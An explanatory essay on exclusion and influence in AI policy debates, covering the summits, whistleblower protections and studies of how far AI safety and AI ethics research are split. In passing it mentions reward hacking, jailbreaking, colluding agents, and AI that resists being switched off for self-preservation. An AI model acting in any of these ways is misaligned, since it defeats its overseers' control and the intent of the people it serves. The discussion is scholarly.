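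The letter also got its organisers a hearing that the government had not given them. Connected by Data's representatives appeared on BBC television news and several other channels in the days around the summit. People excluded from official talks can still take part in the public debate, though a television interview doesn't let a union question a company's chief executive in front of ministers.

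The US Senate made the opposite choice in autumn 2023 by inviting a wider range of people to meetings that the public could not watch. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums to educate senators. Guests at the first, on 13 September, included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates. Schumer also invited Liz Shuler, the head of the country's largest union federation, the civil rights lawyer Maya Wiley, and Deborah Raji, who had audited face-analysis software with Joy Buolamwini. Later forums dealt with jobs, elections and privacy as well as "doomsday scenarios".

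Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, both objected to holding the meeting behind closed doors. Schumer had included workers and civil rights groups, but nobody outside could tell whether the senators discounted Raji's views by taking her less seriously than Musk. The privacy probably also favoured famous guests in news coverage, since reporters had to rely on what guests repeated afterwards and were most likely to approach the ones they recognised.

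Poorer countries' formal representation at the summits grew, though unevenly. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration. The ten countries whose leaders endorsed the Seoul Declaration six months later were all rich, although the three African countries joined the ministers' statement the next day. France and India then invited far more governments to Paris and New Delhi. But signing a declaration is weak evidence of having influenced it, because a government with a large AI institute can supply the first draft, and one that sends a single official may not see the text until others have almost finished it.

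The same thing happened outside the summits. In September 2024, the United Nations' advisory body on AI examined seven prominent international AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven rich countries belonged to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none. This is good evidence that many countries were left out, because AI will affect every country and most had no part in writing the initiatives' principles.

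### The wrong subject or too little influence

The way a debate is framed can exclude people by making their knowledge seem irrelevant. Because the British government defined its Bletchley summit as being about frontier AI, an expert on courtroom risk scores had little to contribute to most sessions, however famous or well funded. People can also be excluded because they lack money, fame or access. A little-known researcher on loss of control had the right subject for the summit but would still have struggled to get one of the 100 places. Both problems may have affected the union leaders, since their subject was marginal to the agenda and places were limited.

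Talk of extinction can't be the main reason that industry dominates AI coverage, though it may have worsened the imbalance after 2023. If the extinction frame keeps affected people out of the news, they should appear more often in periods when reporters seldom write about extinction. The 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied come from such a period, 2021 and 2022, yet people from companies appeared in 155 of them and activists in eight.

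Money and access explain that dominance better. A company has press officers, a product to demonstrate and employees who know about systems that nobody outside has used. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how American companies might use such advantages to achieve regulatory capture, in which policy serves an industry at the public's expense. Researchers in another study identified 27 patterns of corporate influence in news articles from around major international AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Both studies help to show how influence works, but they cannot measure how often it succeeds, because experts can only give their judgement and news articles cover only the lobbying that reporters notice.

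The remedies also differ. A host who has defined the problem too narrowly can add a session on jobs, but a small charity in Nairobi that can't afford the flight would still need a travel grant.

### Everyone feels ignored

Emily Bender complained in September 2026 about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to Prospect's summary of her view, reporters too readily believed people inside the industry, whether those people were promoting AI or warning about it, and ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box". The magazine gave an example from the BBC's *Newsnight*, where the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton called a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade "not unreasonable".

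Bender complains about people being both left out and discounted, and an earlier study provides some data on the discounting. Barakat found that when the *New York Times* described what a technology could do, it usually reserved the plain word "expert" for people from technology companies. It called one Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and often cast academics and campaigners as sceptics or contrarians regardless of what they had claimed. One article named individuals from industry but attributed warnings about jobs and disinformation only to "civil society groups and academics". These examples are well chosen, but they come from one newspaper and predate the coverage Bender was describing by two and a half years. Nobody has published a comparable study of coverage from September 2026.

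The label "sceptic" can also be accurate. Bender doubts that language models understand anything, and readers benefit from knowing that. The label becomes unfair if a reporter introduces Hinton by his Nobel prize and Bender only by her opinion, even though she is a professor of linguistics talking about systems that produce language. A researcher could check for this unequal treatment by recording the titles reporters give to people on each side and whether they challenge each person's claims.

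Other critics say that people funded by effective altruists are over-represented, and that neither the press nor politicians disclose the connection. In October 2023 Politico reported that Coefficient Giving had funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that these fellows would steer Congress towards extinction risks and away from present harms. Horizon denied pushing fellows towards any particular view. Similar funding has helped pay for reporters whom the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places in newsrooms.

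The funding is well documented, partly because Coefficient Giving publishes its grants. The claim of over-representation lacks comparable evidence. Supporting it would require comparing the share of committee advisers or newspaper sources who had received such money with the share among all qualified specialists. Even a high share might be hard to interpret, because Coefficient Giving pays for much of the research on AI safety and reporters may have few independent specialists to choose from.

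Non-disclosure is easier to check, because a researcher could see whether every article that quotes a grantee mentions the grant. Critics should apply the same rule to AI ethics, whose main organisations depend on the Ford and MacArthur foundations. The Open Society Foundations paid for the Hermes Center's study of the Italian press, and the researchers say so on its first page. Disclosure matters most when the funder has a stake in the conclusion, and less when the speaker is one of thousands whom a large foundation supports.

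People who fear extinction instead report years of ridicule. They often appeared in the news but were not taken seriously. Some of the ridicule is on record, such as the laughter in the White House briefing room in March 2023. In May 2023, the organisers of the one-sentence statement said they wanted to make it easier for people to voice their concern, which suggests that the signatories knew colleagues who had kept quiet.

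Nobody seems to have counted how often reporters mocked the fear or how many researchers hid it, so the evidence is mostly individual incidents and people's memories. Criticism is also different from ridicule, because a reporter who explains why a prediction seems unlikely has given it a hearing, while one who jokes about *The Terminator* has not.

This complaint and Bender's can both be true. Reporters could have laughed at warnings of extinction in 2015 and failed to question them in 2026, especially since one of the people issuing them had won a Nobel prize in between. The two communities may also be remembering different forums. Someone whom colleagues mocked at academic conferences might have faced few challenges from podcasters.

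Technologists who think both present harms and the risk of extinction are exaggerated have the weakest case for saying they go unheard. People from industry are the largest group of sources in the British and American counts. Their employers don't always share that optimism in public, but a company that wants to describe its product's benefits usually has a platform.

### Contracts and whistleblowers

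The best evidence that companies have stopped people from speaking is in their own contracts. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and not to reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance and later co-founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign.

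Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. The threat could still have kept people quiet, because those who signed could not know that the company would never act on it. Nobody can say how much criticism the public missed, since a former employee who said nothing might have feared for their shares or simply had no complaint. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that it had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and it released the people concerned from those terms.

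On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They asked companies to make four promises:

- not to ban or punish criticism about risks;
- to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
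- to allow open criticism, as long as it protected trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who went public after other methods had failed.

The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report something illegal, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An engineer who thought a company was releasing a dangerous model too early might have had no violation to report. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The risks it listed ranged from worsening inequality and misinformation to loss of control and extinction, so the right the signatories demanded would have protected people on both sides of the dispute.

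AI ethics researchers have also faced restraints on speech, as in Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru over "Stochastic Parrots". Some of her colleagues may have chosen less controversial subjects afterwards, but a count of published papers would not show this. Other AI company employees have spoken openly, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

Legislators have given some of these employees legal protection. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to their managers or the authorities. Under the law, a danger is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide a way to report such dangers anonymously inside the company. Connecticut passed protection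 for AI whistleblowers in 2026. In Congress, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill in May 2025, with support from both parties.

California protects warnings about catastrophic AI risks. Warnings about bias seem to fall outside that threshold, but the state's general law protects employees who report lawbreaking, including illegal discrimination in hiring or lending. Neither protection clearly applies to harms that are legal and too small to count as catastrophic. For example, an employee might discover that a chatbot encourages lonely users to depend on it, or that a program often misjudges applicants without breaking any discrimination law.

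SB 53 also covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. It does little for the contract workers, many of them in poorer countries, who label data and filter violent or sexual material out of AI systems. They often sign confidentiality agreements, and the firms that hire them can replace them quickly.

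## Do AI safety and AI ethics researchers work apart?

Co-authorship gives some idea of how much contact AI safety and AI ethics researchers have with each other, which counts of news sources can't show. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, traced co-authorship at twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of ties joined researchers in the same category, and called the divide structural rather than merely rhetorical. The two groups seem to write together less often than chance would predict, but 83.1% is a poor guide to how much less.

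### How to sort 6,442 papers

Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. In a network of co-authors, it is the share of co-author pairs in which both people belong to the same group. If ten pairs of researchers have written papers together, and in eight of those pairs both researchers work in the same field, homophily is 80%.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025. Nine of their sources cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in the ethics or security of AI. They listed 114 safety terms, such as "existential risk" and "reward hacking" (when a system earns a high score in a way its makers didn't intend), and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". In a trial on 225 papers of known type, the terms matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but they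 also matched many papers that didn't belong, so Roytburg and Miller had a language model read the title and abstract of each matching paper and reject those mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

The lists of terms, not the language model, then determined each paper's category. Papers with only safety terms counted as safety, those with only ethics terms as ethics, and those with both as mixed. The same rule, applied to all of an author's papers together, determined the author's category. The network includes only authors with at least two papers.

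| | Safety | Ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with at least two papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Half the people in the network are mixed, which seems odd given the deep split between the fields. This is partly because a single term from the other field's list is enough to make an author mixed. Suppose researchers never leave their own field, but each of their papers has a 9.5% chance of including a term from the other list. About 18% of those with two papers would be mixed, and about 63% of those with ten. The mixed group may therefore include a specialist in reward hacking who once used the word "copyright", as well as people who divide their careers evenly between the two fields.

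The lists also separate words that researchers use for similar things. "Explainability" is a safety term and "transparency" an ethics term, so a paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could fall into any of the three categories depending on its wording. The safety category also covers much more than worry about catastrophe. The instructions to the language model included a paper on making language models less likely to produce harmful content as an example of a safety paper. Many people who write such papers may have no opinion about extinction, so a gap between the safety and ethics categories is not quite the same as the quarrel between the two camps.

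### What to compare 83.1% with

Some ties would stay within a group even if researchers chose their partners at random. The chance that two random people belong to the same group is the sum of the squares of the groups' shares. With all three groups, it is 0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51², or about 38%. With only the safety and ethics groups, which split 55% to 45%, it is about 51%.

The published figures fit the second baseline. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were within their own field. These percentages give the overall figure of 83.1% only if there are just two groups. Out of every 100 ties, about 47 would then join two safety researchers, 36 two ethics researchers, and 17 a researcher from each field. If ties formed at random, about 49 would cross between the fields, so by this count researchers cross about a third as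 often as chance predicts.

Roytburg and Miller's definitions rule out a paper by a pure safety researcher and a pure ethics researcher, because it would be on both their records and make at least one of them mixed. The 17 crossings must therefore involve mixed authors who were counted on one side, but Roytburg and Miller do not describe this step. They also write that more than four in five collaborations are between people who focus exclusively on safety or ethics, which does not follow from a count that includes mixed authors.

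A more serious problem is that the same papers determine both the researchers' categories and the ties between them. Suppose that everyone writes two papers, each with a different partner, and that each pair tosses a coin to choose between safety and ethics. Nobody prefers their own field, but two people who write a safety paper together can't then count as ethics researchers. Every tie between two researchers who have each worked in only one field would therefore join people of the same category, and homophily among them would be 100%.

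Counting a joint paper towards both co-authors' categories makes them look more alike, which raises the figure by an unknown amount. This can't explain the whole figure, because researchers do specialise. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the categories at random, and found that it was very unlikely to be due to chance. Shuffling can't correct the problem, because it also breaks the link between researchers' categories and the papers they wrote together. A better test would classify each researcher in a pair using only the papers written without the other.

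### The people in the middle

Researchers who have never written together may still have a co-author in common, or be linked by a longer chain. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs such chains could connect within five steps:

| Pair | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |
| One of each, with categories shuffled at random | 21.5% |

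Safety and ethics researchers are harder to connect with each other than they would be if field made no difference. But two ethics researchers are slightly harder still to connect, so some of the distance between the fields may exist because ethics research itself is scattered. Within seven steps, 33.8% of cross-field pairs were connected, compared with an average of 34.8% for pairs in the same field, a difference that was not statistically significant.

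The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest chains between the two fields. A professor who writes about jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) with one student and about gender bias with another can connect dozens of people who have never met. Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact between the fields was fragile because it depended on so few people.

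Roytburg and Miller's own comparison weakens that conclusion. When they shuffled the categories, the same 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in the network write with a great many others, and it has little to do with safety and ethics. They also stress that the share of chains through the top 1% fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected authors. It had to, because the 46 were among the 100, and it fell to zero in the shuffled networks too. The change in homophily is more informative. Homophily rose from 83.1% to 85.8% without those 100 people and to 90.7% without the top 400, which suggests that prolific authors work across the divide more than others.

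### Similar subjects, different questions

Researchers who never write together may still study the same problems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. They took 1,770 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they collected 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the work of 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

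Only the ethics papers dealt much with software that manages workers or with people who can't appeal against an automated decision, and only the safety papers dealt much with AI that improves itself or with agents that collude. But the two researchers found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including weak governance, misleading tests of what AI can do, and malicious use.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers often ask different questions about the same subject. Both want to understand why a model produces a given answer, but an ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected applicant can act on, while a safety researcher may want to find the part of the model that produced the answer, in order to monitor or control it. Both also test AI systems, but ethics researchers check whether the results are fair, while safety researchers check for misuse or loss of control.

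Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to compare the papers' language, and found that the two fields had grown more alike over the years. Safety papers moved towards the typical ethics paper more than the reverse. The cause is unclear. Safety researchers may have taken up social questions, or both fields may now be writing about chatbots. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform. The list of shared risks is also uncertain because one person categorised all the papers using only their titles and abstracts.

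### Who counts as working on AI safety?

How far apart AI safety and AI ethics are depends on how each field is defined, and researchers disagree about how to define AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under this definition, an audit of biased hiring software would be safety research, and most of AI ethics would be part of AI safety. But they argue that the definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field.

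In an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) objected to treating AI safety as a synonym for work on existential risk. They argued that this could exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn those who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search completed in November 2023. The largest of eight groups dealt with faulty or unusual data, such as wrongly labelled images that make a program less accurate. Papers that discussed existential risk directly were a small part of the smallest group.

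The review is good evidence that much technical safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but weaker evidence about the community that calls itself AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched papers on AI for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so their results would include a paper on robust image recognition by an engineer who had never heard of that community. They acknowledge that they left out online forums such as LessWrong, where people who worry about extinction do much of their arguing.

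Those forums are important because people who feared extinction built much of their field outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study in the online journal *First Monday*, argues that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one, which sustains itself by recruiting people and producing knowledge in ways that reinforce each other. The study draws on four areas of activity, including web forums, career advice and AI forecasting. For example, a student might read about extinction on a forum, get career advice from people who share the concern and then take a job producing research for the same readers. The study doesn't examine parallel communities, so it can't show whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics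 or other young fields.

Some scholars want to change what safety research covers. Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued in the *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?* that the technical agenda then dominating AI safety could not answer the most important questions. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson had led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Like Crawford and Calo in 2016, they wanted a sociotechnical approach, in which researchers study an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. They also noted that big companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

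A broader definition would give people in AI ethics a claim on the money and political attention that safety attracts, so it has opponents. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, an executive at the investment firm Founders Fund, called the mixing of terms purposeful and absurd. He said preventing human extinction was obviously different from worrying about who appears in AI-generated pictures, and that the confusion helped people obsessed with diversity. The two problems do differ, but that doesn't settle which of them the word "safety" should cover, since engineers use it for preventing both plane crashes and slips on a factory floor.

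### What AI researchers think of each risk

Most AI researchers belong to neither community, and their opinions help show which concerns the profession accepts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 he emailed. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

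In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements.

Field found two clusters of belief. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users could always switch off, while those in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. He suggests that scepticism may come partly from unfamiliarity with safety research, since 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off.

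The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and disagreeing that people overstate catastrophic risk was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The influence may also run the other way, because people who already worry about catastrophe have more reason to read about it. Field gave each participant a short text, usually an argument or story about the dangers of advanced technology, and found no clear change in their views. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the arguments should have had more effect, although one short text may not be enough to change anyone's mind.

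Field did not ask people to rate present harms, but a few respondents raised them when he asked about misconceptions. One thought the most pressing risk at the time was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another complained that people imagine only rogue AI and overlook damage that slowly accumulates in society, much like the accumulative risk Kasirzadeh describes.

A much larger survey covered both kinds of risk. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those it contacted. According to Field, roughly 40% saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. More than half thought each of six scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. The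 questions about catastrophe and the six scenarios used different scales, so we can't tell exactly how much more common one worry was than the other. But the answers don't suggest that researchers fear either extinction or present harms and not both.

Low response rates make the results of both surveys uncertain, because people with strong views on AI risk may be more likely to reply. Both surveys also predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In Field's survey, 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, and some of them may have changed their minds since then.

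### Working apart without shutting anyone out

AI safety and AI ethics researchers have ordinary reasons to work apart. An engineer who trains software agents in simulated worlds and a sociologist who interviews benefit claimants use different methods, read different journals and need different kinds of colleague. Even if Roytburg and Miller's figure were exact, it would not show whether the fields are friendly, indifferent or hostile to each other, or whether either keeps the other out of the media.

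Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish several ways in which the two communities treat each other. In "radical confrontation", people try to discredit the other side. In "disengagement", they refuse to discuss the disagreement, and in "compartmentalized coexistence", they attend the same events and divide up the work without discussing how it fits together. All three could produce the same lack of joint papers, but only confrontation is an attempt to deny the other side a hearing. (They recommend a fourth approach, in which researchers look for shared problems to work on.)

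Counting co-authored papers also misses a lot of contact between the two communities. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) records that researchers from both spent two days talking at Stanford University in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Roytburg and Miller say that they measured social and institutional separation, not a complete lack of shared ideas. Ideas also crossed without collaboration when the 2023 pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors then attacked the letter.

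Roytburg and Miller nevertheless think the divide has spread to public policy. Their example is the international report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, which in their view largely neglected bias and fairness. But the January 2025 edition has a section on bias and credits Deborah Raji, Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, among others. Bias may have deserved more space, but AI safety researchers had not excluded their critics from the project.

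To show that one field excludes the other, a researcher would need evidence about the people who control access, for example that reviewers from one community rejected papers from the other that neutral reviewers would accept, or that a minister's adviser removed critics from a guest list. The editors of the *First Monday* issue that included the study of AI safety's culture instead blame a few industrialists, whose "power, wealth, and ideology" they say limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If they are right, some criticisms of the industry would be hard to publish even if safety and ethics researchers wrote every paper together.
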